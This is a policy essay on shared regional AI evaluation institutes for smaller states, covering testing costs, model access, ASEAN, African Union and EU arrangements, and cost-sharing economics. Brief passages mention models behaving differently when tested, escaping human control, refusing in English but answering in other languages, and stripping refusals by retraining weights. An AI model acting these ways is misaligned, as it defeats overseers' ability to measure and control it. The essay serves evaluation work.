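# Shared AI evaluation institutes and computing for smaller states: lessons from regional pooling in finance and development

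## What testing an AI system requires and why many states cannot do it alone

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. The companies that build AI models test their own products, and since 2023 a few governments, Britain's among the first, have set up public institutes that test them too. Most states have no such institute, but their ministries, hospitals and banks buy AI systems, many built abroad, and their citizens use the same chatbots as everyone else.

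One proposed remedy is pooling, in which several states provide a service through one shared body. Regional organisations already pool bank supervision, aviation inspection, medicines review and public audit. Their record is evidence on whether a shared institute for AI evaluation would work, though the answer also depends heavily on what an evaluation involves.

### One evaluation from start to finish

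In a fairly modest case, a government suspects that fraudsters are using a commercial chatbot to write phishing messages in the national language to trick people into giving up passwords or money. It wants to know how much the chatbot helps the fraudsters.

The officials first have to turn this suspicion into a question that a test can answer. They must decide, for example, whether the harm is any phishing message or only one good enough to fool a typical reader, and whether a model that refuses nine times out of ten counts as safe. This takes people rather than machines, including someone from the police or a bank who knows local fraud and someone who knows how models behave. Much of the power over an evaluation also lies in these decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls what in African evaluation projects and in joint tests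 by governments. It divides design authority, the power to decide what to test, how to test it and how to score the results, into two parts. Those with framework authority define the harm, the metrics and the scoring, while those with only content authority supply tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set.

The testers then need tasks. For a chatbot, these are prompts, perhaps several hundred, each asking for help with fraud in a slightly different way. For an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions such as browsing or sending email, the testers must build a small simulated environment with fake inboxes and bank pages. Native speakers have to write or at least correct the prompts, since a scam translated from English may look nothing like the ones in circulation. Real fraud messages are good raw material, but they contain personal data, so the testers need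 a legal basis for holding them. Tasks on severe risks require scarcer experts, who know enough virology or network security to write a question whose answer would matter, and who must then keep the question secret.

Testers also need access to the model. Anyone with a credit card can send prompts to most commercial models through an API, the interface that developers sell to programmers, but the terms of service may forbid the tests. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, and that some have called for a legal safe harbour. Testing a model before its release requires an agreement with the developer, who is often free to refuse. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for download, mostly avoid these problems and are no longer poor substitutes for closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute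 found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. A state that tests only open models is therefore studying capabilities roughly half a year behind the frontier, at least in that field.

Running the test requires compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so testers try each task several times. With 500 tasks, ten attempts at each, five languages and four models, the total is 100,000 runs. That is affordable for short chat replies but may not be for agents that work on a problem for hours. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK institute argued that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models when they rely on cheaper evaluations,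 and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A tester short of money will tend to find a model less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

Language adds to the cost of testing. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of poorly served languages pay more for each unit of useful output, and because prices are set in dollars, the local cost changes with the exchange rate. Software adds little to the cost, since the AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its toolkit for running tests. Testing agents also requires secure, isolated computers. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing.

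A program can score some outputs automatically, such as whether an agent reached a hidden file, but deciding whether a phishing message would fool a pensioner requires judgement. People cannot realistically read 100,000 replies, so testers commonly have another AI model mark them using a written guide. That model may itself be weak in the language being tested.

People therefore have to mark a sample by hand and compare. They also have to read the records of individual runs, because a low score can come from a harmless model, a broken tool or a clumsy prompt, and work out how far chance could have moved the result. If a model succeeds at a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin is about ten percentage points either way with 100 tasks and about three with 1,000. A state that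 can afford only 100 tasks cannot reliably tell a model that helps fraudsters 45 per cent of the time from one that helps them 55 per cent of the time.

Publishing the findings can also require permission, either from the developer, if the access agreement covers them, or from the ministry that commissioned the work. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for child-welfare risk. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been published.

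Finally, test results start to go out of date when the developer updates the model. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry that houses the AI Security Institute, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Repeating tests on that scale requires staff who stay, test tasks that are kept up to date, and computing that will still be available the next year. Adan and colleagues include this continuity in their definition of independent evaluation, which requires freedom to judge and report, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. An evaluator can have some of these without the others. For example, a team may be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on computing that a provider can withdraw.

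### Black-box access and access to internals

A tester with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot inspect its internal workings. This access is enough for the phishing test. Black-box testing can show that a model will do something harmful, since one harmful reply is proof, but it cannot show that the model never will, because an untried prompt might have worked. It also reveals little about why the model answered as it did.

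Access to internals means access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the calculations between input and output. A tester who holds the weights can briefly retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then measure the ability that the refusals hid. The tester can also calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely, where a black-box tester has to guess. Testers with this access can also look for internal signs that the model treats a test differently from ordinary use, but the methods for doing so are new, and interpreting their results takes specialists.

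Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Casper and others, argue that black-box access prevents rigorous evaluation of many properties that matter for safety. They also use AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation. It sets open-ended querying as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal, together with enough time, enough compute for exploratory testing, and testers' control over scope, methods and presentation.

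Developers of closed models decide who gets access and what kind. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, and its collaborations with companies give it what it calls privileged access to their development approaches. Anyone can study the internals of an open-weight model if they have hardware with enough memory to hold it.

### Severe risks and systems in local use

Smaller states may want to test AI systems for two different purposes. The first is to find out whether the most advanced models pose severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, enabling large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The second is to find out whether the systems used in their own hospitals, welfare offices and schools do what the seller promised, in local languages and for local people.

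Test results for severe risks vary little from country to country. For example, a model that can find software flaws in London can also do so in Suva. One good test could therefore serve many states. The main obstacle is that a developer, usually a foreign one, controls the model.

Test results for systems in local use can differ from one country to another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard review three audits of commercial face and speech recognition services in India, all of which found that services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Access to locally used systems should be easier to get, since the government is often the buyer and can write testing rights into the contract, but officials do not always want to. Amnesty International could not complete its audit of Samagra Vedika, a system that matches records about residents of the Indian state of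 Telangana, because it could not get access.

Very little of this local testing happens. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The few audits that exist suggest that the lack of testing matters. The child-welfare model turned out to be largely detecting poverty, and it often scored children who had no record in its training data.

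Both authors write for Eticas, which carried out much of the work they count and would gain if funders began to demand audits. Their figure also depends on definitions, and their strictest count is ten to fifteen. They further argue that the national AI institutes will not fill the gap, because governments designed them to watch frontier models. That is a little too sweeping, since the AI Security Institute tests models both before and after launch. But testing a launched model is different from studying how a benefits office uses it, and they seem to be right on that narrower point.

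### Staff and budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Britain's institute is an outlier. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute at about $10 million and a few dozen staff. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has the fullest comparison of individual budgets. It dates from 2024 and the sums cover different periods, so they give only a sense of scale.

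| Body | Money | What the sum covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | One financial year, as of 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | 2024/25 | Centre for Future Generations |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Initial budget, including work on regulation | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
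| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Set-up grant, 2022 | Centre for Future Generations |

Even the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had an uncertain status. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

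A small state would pay as much as Britain did for the same evaluation, such as the 100,000 runs in the phishing test. Britain spends roughly one pound per resident per year on its institute. At that rate, a state of one million people would have about £1 million a year to buy compute and pay specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that lack of capacity is not the root of the problem, because skills appear once someone requires evaluation and pays for it. They point to Brazil, whose national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but allots less than half of one per cent, or $21 million at most, to oversight and governance. The argument is persuasive for a country of Brazil's size, which could pay for a well-staffed institute if it chose to. It is much weaker for a small island state that has no such plan from which to fund oversight.

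### Pooling and the levels of delegation

Pooling means that states share the work of testing, whereas a regional programme that trains national staff leaves each state to run its own tests. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes both arrangements in its *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011), which gives guidance to states that want a regional safety body. Members may set up joint courses for their technical staff. They may also form a cooperative inspectorate, whose inspectors remain employees of their own governments but carry out inspections for the regional body when it needs them. Such an inspectorate counts as pooling even though the regional body may employ very few people. In AI evaluation, a virologist from one member state and a linguist from another might work on the same test on behalf of all the members. If a trained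 official leaves for a private company, a state that relied on training alone may lose its only tester, whereas a pool would still have others.

How much the members delegate is a separate question. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) Concept of Operations* (2018), a plan for vetting regional safety bodies, distinguishes three levels of delegation, which apply to AI evaluation as follows.

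| Level | What the shared body does in aviation | What it would do in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Drafts rules and manuals for states to adapt, coordinates a pool of experts, develops software | Drafts testing guides and contract clauses on model access, keeps a list of experts, maintains shared test software |
| 2. Operational assistance | Carries out inspections to support a state's decision on a licence, recommends corrections without power to enforce them, trains inspectors | Obtains the model, runs and scores the tests, and reports to each member, which decides whether to buy, restrict or allow the system |
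| 3. Acting as the authority | Issues, amends or revokes licences and certificates, and puts regulations into force | Approves or bars a system with legal effect in the member states, or issues binding rules |

At every level the state remains responsible for the outcome, because in ICAO's terms it delegates functions and not responsibilities. For Level 2, ICAO also expects the national authority to keep enough expertise to review the shared body's report before it decides. This condition would be hard to meet in AI evaluation. A member with nobody able to understand a technical report would sign whatever it received, and the shared institute would in effect make the decision.

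Level 3 is harder to apply to AI. An airline cannot operate without a certificate, but few states require a licence for an AI model, so a shared institute would often have no binding decision to make. The closest case is the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act and was the only body in the Centre for Future Generations comparison with regulatory powers. Even in aviation, only three of the fifteen regional bodies in ICAO's *Basic Information About RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) report any Level 3 function.

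## The case for a shared regional institute

Most supporters of a shared AI institute want it to give advice or run tests and leave each government to decide what to do with the results. Few want it to license or ban AI systems. Supporters argue that a small state cannot cover the fixed costs alone, that experts are scarce, that a bloc bargains better with developers, and that neighbours share languages and risks.

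### Costs, experts, bargaining and languages

An evaluation costs a small state as much as a large one, but ten governments that shared the results could split the cost. A shortage of computing strengthens the case. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and 2 per cent of its data centres, according to Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They argue that African groups therefore struggle to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, a core part of many national institutes' work.

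Those percentages probably overstate the problem for some tests. A tester who sends prompts to a closed model uses the developer's computers, and one who runs an open-weight model can rent machines abroad. Their constraint is money, which is still a reason to pool funds.

Skilled people are harder to rent. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey used by Segun and colleagues, found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, by governments or anyone else, in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. The count is old, because data collection ended in November 2023, but the bar was also low. A country could be counted without employing anyone who had ever tested a model. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three of the survey's categories, and part of that evidence was a passage in its digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy.

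Southeast Asia is richer but has a similar problem. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), which draws on six roundtables with specialists and officials, lists poor data, weak cybersecurity and limited capacity among the difficulties that governments across the region share. It recommends more cooperation on training, research and catastrophic risks. ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, went further in a commentary on Malaysia's plans for the region. It argued that a regional network "could be a more practical solution than standalone institutes", given the differences in resources between neighbours.

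ISIS Malaysia also argued that governments with little experience of AI may fail to recognise its harms, such as algorithmic bias or new kinds of identity theft. If so, the states that most need an evaluation may be the last to ask for one. This favours a shared body that runs its own programme of tests over one that waits for requests.

A shared institute would still have to hire from the region's existing experts. If a region has twenty people who can run a serious evaluation and the institute hires fifteen of them, the national regulators may have nobody left who can understand its reports. The institute would therefore have to train people as well as employ them, and training the first useful group would take years.

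Small countries have little bargaining power because a developer loses almost nothing by refusing one of them. Segun and colleagues want African states to negotiate "collectively with global technology providers for fair terms and enhanced security safeguards." They would give this job to an annual forum of all 55 African Union members, with a mandate of at least ten years, rather than to the institute.

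A bloc has leverage only if its members are willing to act together and stop buying from a developer that withholds access, and a member that badly wanted the product would have a reason to keep buying. Even a united bloc might account for too little of a developer's revenue to matter. Pooling probably improves the odds of getting a meeting and a standard contract, but access to unreleased models or their internals is a much larger request.

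Shared languages and risks make a stronger case for a regional institute among some groups of states than among others. Kiswahili is spoken in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and Malay in Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore, so one set of prompts could serve several governments with modest changes. Countries also face similar frauds. Segun and colleagues describe criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, and any country where people send money by phone could use a test built around that trick.

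But Africa has roughly 2,000 languages. Segun and colleagues call for tests in at least 25 of them, which would be a large advance but would still leave most out. They also stress how diverse the continent is, and Chua and colleagues call diversity "a double-edged sword" for cooperation in Southeast Asia. The argument from language is therefore stronger for smaller groups of states that share a language, such as the Kiswahili-speaking countries, than for a body covering a whole continent.

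### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a continental institute. The 25 authors work mainly at African universities and research centres, and include Adan and Wiaterek, who later wrote the study of who controls evaluations. Their proposed institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and develop policies to reduce them. It would also try to secure enough advanced computing to evaluate frontier models, with other AI systems doing part of the evaluation.

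The institute would work with scholars and officials across the continent, set up local teams on particular problems such as the manipulation of public opinion, and help national regulators build their own skills. It would also represent African priorities abroad. Kenya is the only African member of the group of government AI institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

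In a companion proposal, Segun and colleagues call for an early-warning system that detects deepfakes and coordinated disinformation across social media, messaging and radio, and for public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in the 25 or more languages. They cite Kiswahili and Oromo as languages in which inflammatory stories spread with little monitoring. The benchmarks may be the most practical part of the plan, because a team could start with two or three languages, any developer or government could use the results, and the benchmarks would not require privileged access to a model.

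The plan has much less detail on how the institute would run. It calls for a well-resourced body but gives no budget, host state, voting rule or formula for contributions. It is also unclear how the institute would divide its work between local and foreign models. Local models are easier to test because their developers are nearby and may welcome help. But many of the dangers that Segun and colleagues describe, such as content moderation failures in Ethiopia and election disinformation, involve products from large foreign companies.

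The African Union has taken smaller steps. Its continental AI strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The Union has since appointed such an advisory group. Neither the conference nor the group is a testing body, but one could build on existing laws in many member states. Segun and colleagues count 36 of 54 countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. To collect real scam messages from a dozen members, an institute would need to comply with every applicable data protection law.

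### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has got further than the African Union, at least on paper. In January 2025 its digital ministers endorsed a Malaysian project for a regional AI safety network. Malaysia's digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. Heads of government adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025.

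The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and helping to develop national and regional safeguards. ASEAN's leaders left the operating framework and a "sustainable funding model" to their ministers, and asked Malaysia to return with a formal proposal. MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government body that hosted the feasibility study, says in its release *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) that the network will support two existing groups of officials, one on digital affairs generally and one on AI governance.

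All of the listed functions are advisory, which is Level 1 on the scale ICAO uses for aviation bodies. None requires the network to obtain a model, test it and report to a member. ISIS Malaysia had envisioned a somewhat broader role, including research on tools for detecting bias, but it also put definitions, guidelines and ethics in the first phase, followed by training and pilot projects.

Progress since the summit has been slow. The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026, and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). Six months later, on 18 July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, was still saying in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

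Nine months after the declaration, ASEAN had chosen a city for the secretariat but had not formally established the network. None of these official accounts mentions a laboratory, an annual budget or a completed test. Russo, O'Connor and colleagues wrote in *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 article for the OECD's AI policy site, that for governments in the region "the real challenge is no longer defining principles but making them work in practice." Their example of a government that does test AI systems was Singapore, which has its own national institute.

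A slow start does not show that the design is wrong, since regional bodies often take years to open. A voluntary network was probably all that eleven very different governments could agree on. ISIS Malaysia had expected conflicting interests and long deliberations. It also doubted that Malaysia's new National AI Office was ready to lead the region and said that the office should first strengthen its expertise at home.

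ISIS Malaysia suggested ASEAN's human rights commission as a model, describing it as a partial success in bringing governments and civil society together. The commission decides by consensus, though, and has no power to investigate complaints. An AI institute that worked the same way could produce useful guidance, but any member could block a test that might embarrass it.

### The European Union's shared experts and testing structures

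The European Union has written shared expertise into law. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI products, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act offers the 27 member states, many of which are small, two kinds of technical help.

One is a scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers, which Article 68 requires the Commission to set up. The experts advise the AI Office, help it develop methods for evaluating models and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the Union. Article 69 gives every member state the right to call on these experts for help with its own enforcement, so Malta, with a little over half a million people, has the same right as Germany. A state may have to pay a fee, but the Commission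 must take account of the need for all members to have effective access when it sets the rates.

The other kind of help is laboratory work. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures." An older product safety law sets their tasks, which are to test products when national authorities or the Commission ask, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. A national authority that suspects a medical AI product of failing on certain patients could send it to one of these structures, receive a report and then decide for itself whether to act. This is Level 2, operational assistance, and close to what supporters of a shared institute want for smaller states elsewhere.

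The Act also gives the Union bargaining power over developers, whereas a voluntary pool has to persuade them to cooperate. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through an API or further technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint members of the panel to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

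These arrangements are too new to show whether a small member can get an expert from the panel quickly, or whether the larger members and the AI Office will take up most of the experts' time. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications for up to 60 places that summer. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the article on testing structures and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026.

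It is also unclear how much of the European Union's approach other regions could copy. The Union already had a common budget, a court and product law before it wrote the AI Act, and its members cannot opt out of the parts they dislike. ASEAN and the African Union would have to get similar results from governments that are free to leave.

### What each member must gain

In a 1965 essay, the economist James Buchanan set out a theory of this kind of arrangement, which he called a club. Members of a club share the cost of something they can all use and can exclude outsiders from, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the bill for the rest but adds to the crowding. The club is at its best size when the harm from the crowding that one more member would cause equals the money that member would save the others.

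Suppose a shared AI institute has a fixed cost of *F*, split equally among *n* members, and each member adds a further cost of *c*. Each member then pays *F*/*n* + *c*. The illustrative figures below assume a fixed cost of $8 million a year for the core team, secure computers and common tests, and $1 million a year per member for work in that member's languages and on its own systems. The last column adds a charge for crowding by assuming that each member also spends $100,000 a year on coordination with each of the others, through meetings, translation and disputes about what to test next.

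| Members | Total cost without coordination | Cost per member without coordination | Cost per member with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $3 million | $3.3 million |
| 10 | $18 million | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |

Ten separate institutes of the same quality would cost $90 million, so the pool saves most of the money even after coordination costs. Going from one member to four cuts each state's cost by almost $6 million, while going from four to ten cuts it by only another $600,000. With these inputs, the cost per member is lowest at nine members, and a pool of twenty would cost each member the same $3.3 million as a pool of four. A few neighbours who get on well could therefore get most of the saving without waiting for a whole continent to agree.

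Each state compares the pool with its own alternatives, so a low total cost is not enough to make it join. Running a national service also brings a government jobs for its graduates, contracts for local firms, foreign aid, and officials who answer to its own ministers. Writers on Pacific island states, where pooling has a mixed record, call these sovereignty benefits. If joining means giving up benefits worth *s*, a state gains from membership only if the value it places on the shared service, *b*, exceeds *F*/*n* + *c* + *s*.

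Suppose a state values the tests at $2.5 million a year and could join a pool of ten. Leaving out coordination costs, it would pay $1.8 million and gain $700,000. But a donor has also offered to fund a small national AI office, and will withdraw the offer if the state joins the pool. If the office's jobs, training and equipment are worth $1 million a year to the government, joining would leave the state $300,000 worse off. It would therefore stay out, even though the national office may never run a test as good as the pool's.

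When one member leaves, the others must each pay more. If every member values the service at $2.5 million, a pool of six is still worthwhile at about $2.3 million each. With five members, the price rises to $2.6 million, and the rest would do better to leave too. Equal shares make this problem worse. A formula that charged larger economies more could keep the poorer members in, provided the larger ones still gained.

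The value of *s* depends partly on how the members design the institute. A host state gives up very little, since it gets the offices, many of the jobs and some prestige. This may help explain why Malaysia has pushed so hard for the ASEAN network and offered to house it. The other members would lose less if the staff worked from their own capitals or stayed on their own governments' payrolls, as the inspectors in some aviation pools do. Donors could also help by paying for a state's membership instead of a rival national office.

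AI evaluation fits Buchanan's theory imperfectly, because outsiders can often use the results without paying. Any government can read a shared institute's published findings on severe risks. Tests of locally used systems matter mainly to the state concerned, so it has a good reason to pay for them, but that work falls mostly under *c*, the part of the cost that pooling does not reduce. The tests that are most expensive to develop are thus the ones whose results states can most easily use without paying. To keep its members, an institute would have to offer them benefits that outsiders could not have, such as confidential reports, help in acting on the results and a say in which models it tests next.

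## The alternatives: national institutes in a network, or reliance on larger evaluators

Smaller states have two alternatives to a shared regional institute. Each state can build its own small team and connect it to the others through common methods. Or they can leave the hardest testing to a few strong evaluators, or to one global body, and use the results. Neither option requires neighbouring states to agree on a budget, a host state and a list of models to test.

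### Expertise in every state

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, points out that a few companies control much of the computing, money and expertise in AI. A government that wants to regulate them may therefore depend on them for the facts. He thinks relying entirely on assessments made elsewhere leaves a similar problem, because a government needs its own expertise to decide which risks to accept.

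His model is the computer emergency response team, a group that investigates and repairs security breaches. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the people who ran the networks had no organised way to respond. A coordination centre opened in the United States afterwards. Separate teams then formed around particular networks, industries and countries, and the centre never became a global authority. In 1990 a forum called FIRST gave the teams a way to exchange information. A flaw that one team found might affect thousands of other networks, so every team gained from the others' work, and each could act on its own network without waiting for permission.

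Komaitis wants every country to have people who understand how AI works in its own institutions, not a frontier laboratory in each. His reason is that a researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with a language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. For the teams to help one another, their tests must be comparable. This requires common standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that a team can handle them safely. Accreditation would put some power back at the centre, because someone must decide which teams qualify.

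The comparison with emergency response teams fits some kinds of AI testing better than others. Those teams investigate their own or their clients' machines, and can usually copy the malicious program and take it apart. A national AI team is in a similar position with an open-weight model, or with hospital software if the contract allows testing. But when a model is closed and unreleased, the team has no copy to take apart. Komaitis himself says AI's structure is far more concentrated than the internet's.

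### What the Network offers

Governments have already built part of what he describes. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the Network) and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

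The European Union's seat covers 27 states, so the ten members represent 35 countries. None is in Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East or South Asia. The membership was the same in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, is for evaluators independent of the developer, including new ones with little money. It covers tests that a computer can mark, often using another AI model. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure, then look for an existing benchmark that measures it, reading some of the questions themselves where they can. A benchmark is of little use if all the leading models already score close to the maximum, or if the models may have seen the questions during training.

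Three principles guide the test itself: comparability, external validity and cost control. For comparability, evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but they need not always use the same prompts. If they want to find out the most that each model can do, they should adapt the prompts to each one, since a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. External validity means that test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical. Cost control means choosing how many questions and repeat attempts to run within the budget.

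The members also share software. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both come with many public benchmarks installed, so a new team can run its first test without writing one. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Seoul meeting by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes further papers by individual members. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then run a light test and go deeper only if it shows something. The Canadian institute's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, recommends sharing aims and methods but withholding dangerous material, such as test data on biological weapons.

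All this would only partly help the officials with the phishing problem. They could learn how to compare four chatbots fairly and how to check an automatic marker. But the guide does not cover building a new test, interpreting the results, testing agents, or probing a model's safeguards, including simple checks of whether it refuses. The officials would still have to work out how to write scam prompts in the national language and what the scores meant. The Network also has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which is probably what a poor state most needs to know. More guides are due, and agents are a priority.

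### Core, associate and observer members

Before the Network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a three-tier structure to admit more countries without slowing down the technical work.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Join all activities, lead groups, help run the Network |
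| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Working groups, some shared resources, a seat at decisions but no vote | Contribute to groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Particular groups or projects, some shared resources | Give expert advice |

A small secretariat would have permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for other core members. A joint fund could help poorer members take part in working groups.

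For a small state, associate membership would be cheap and would bring useful tools and contacts, but little authority over design, because the core members would vote on what the Network did. To get a vote, the state would need an institute. Adan, Guest and Araujo concede that an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication, and mention regional institutes as a way to represent many countries. With regional institutes, the network view and the case for pooling are compatible. A body for Southeast Asia or Africa could hold a core seat, much as the European Union does now.

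### Small teams lose people

The main weakness of a network of national institutes is that many of the teams would be tiny. Suppose a team has one specialist each in security, language and statistics, and each has a one in four chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that the team loses its specialist in at least one field is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. A shared team of nine, with three specialists in each field, loses a field only if all three of its specialists leave. The chance that it loses at least one field is 1 − (1 − 0.25³)³, or just under 5 per cent.

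The departure rate is invented, and staff often leave together, for example after a pay freeze, which would narrow the gap. But private employers do draw staff away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than companies do. Britain can offer those people access to unreleased models, a great deal of computing and a hundred expert colleagues, none of which a three-person office in a small capital can offer. Shared methods are of little use to such an office if all its staff have left.

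Supporters of national teams can reply that much local testing needs more common skills. Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with a German development programme. The systems included a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda. The assessors worked in small teams on modest budgets, found risks worth fixing in every system, and published a method that others can reuse. This is good evidence that such work can be cheap, but weaker evidence that a new national team could do the same, since Eticas says its costs are low because it has done several hundred audits and assessments.

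### One test for many countries

Reliance means using another authority's assessment while keeping the final decision, as many medicines regulators already do. Its supporters want a few strong evaluators to test the most advanced models and other states to act on the findings.

The argument rests on the fact that a model released worldwide has much the same dangerous abilities in every country. A second government that repeats a test of those abilities learns little about its own territory and only checks whether the first evaluator made a mistake.

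The first few additional checks are valuable, but later ones add little. If each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, two evaluators will both miss it 4 per cent of the time and three will all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time, so a tenth would add almost nothing. In practice their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because teams that use the same benchmark and prompts tend to miss the same things. The common methods that make a network's results comparable therefore also make its second opinions less useful. This suggests that the world needs several strong evaluators with different methods, but far fewer than one per state.

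Concentrating the work also makes access to models easier to arrange. A developer might let three institutes test a model in the weeks before release, but it is much less likely to agree to this for fifty, each with its own questions, contracts and security arrangements.

Some of the risks from a model vary between countries. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so the Network has run a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A model that can exploit old software is also a bigger threat to a country whose hospitals still run it. A state that relies on foreign tests therefore still needs a few people who can read a technical report and work out what it means for their country.

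### The Finland and Norway call

Smaller states have begun to ask for this kind of help collectively. In September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at launch. The signatories ranged from Germany and Canada to Iceland, Moldova and Kenya, and Komaitis counted more than 30 countries in mid-October.

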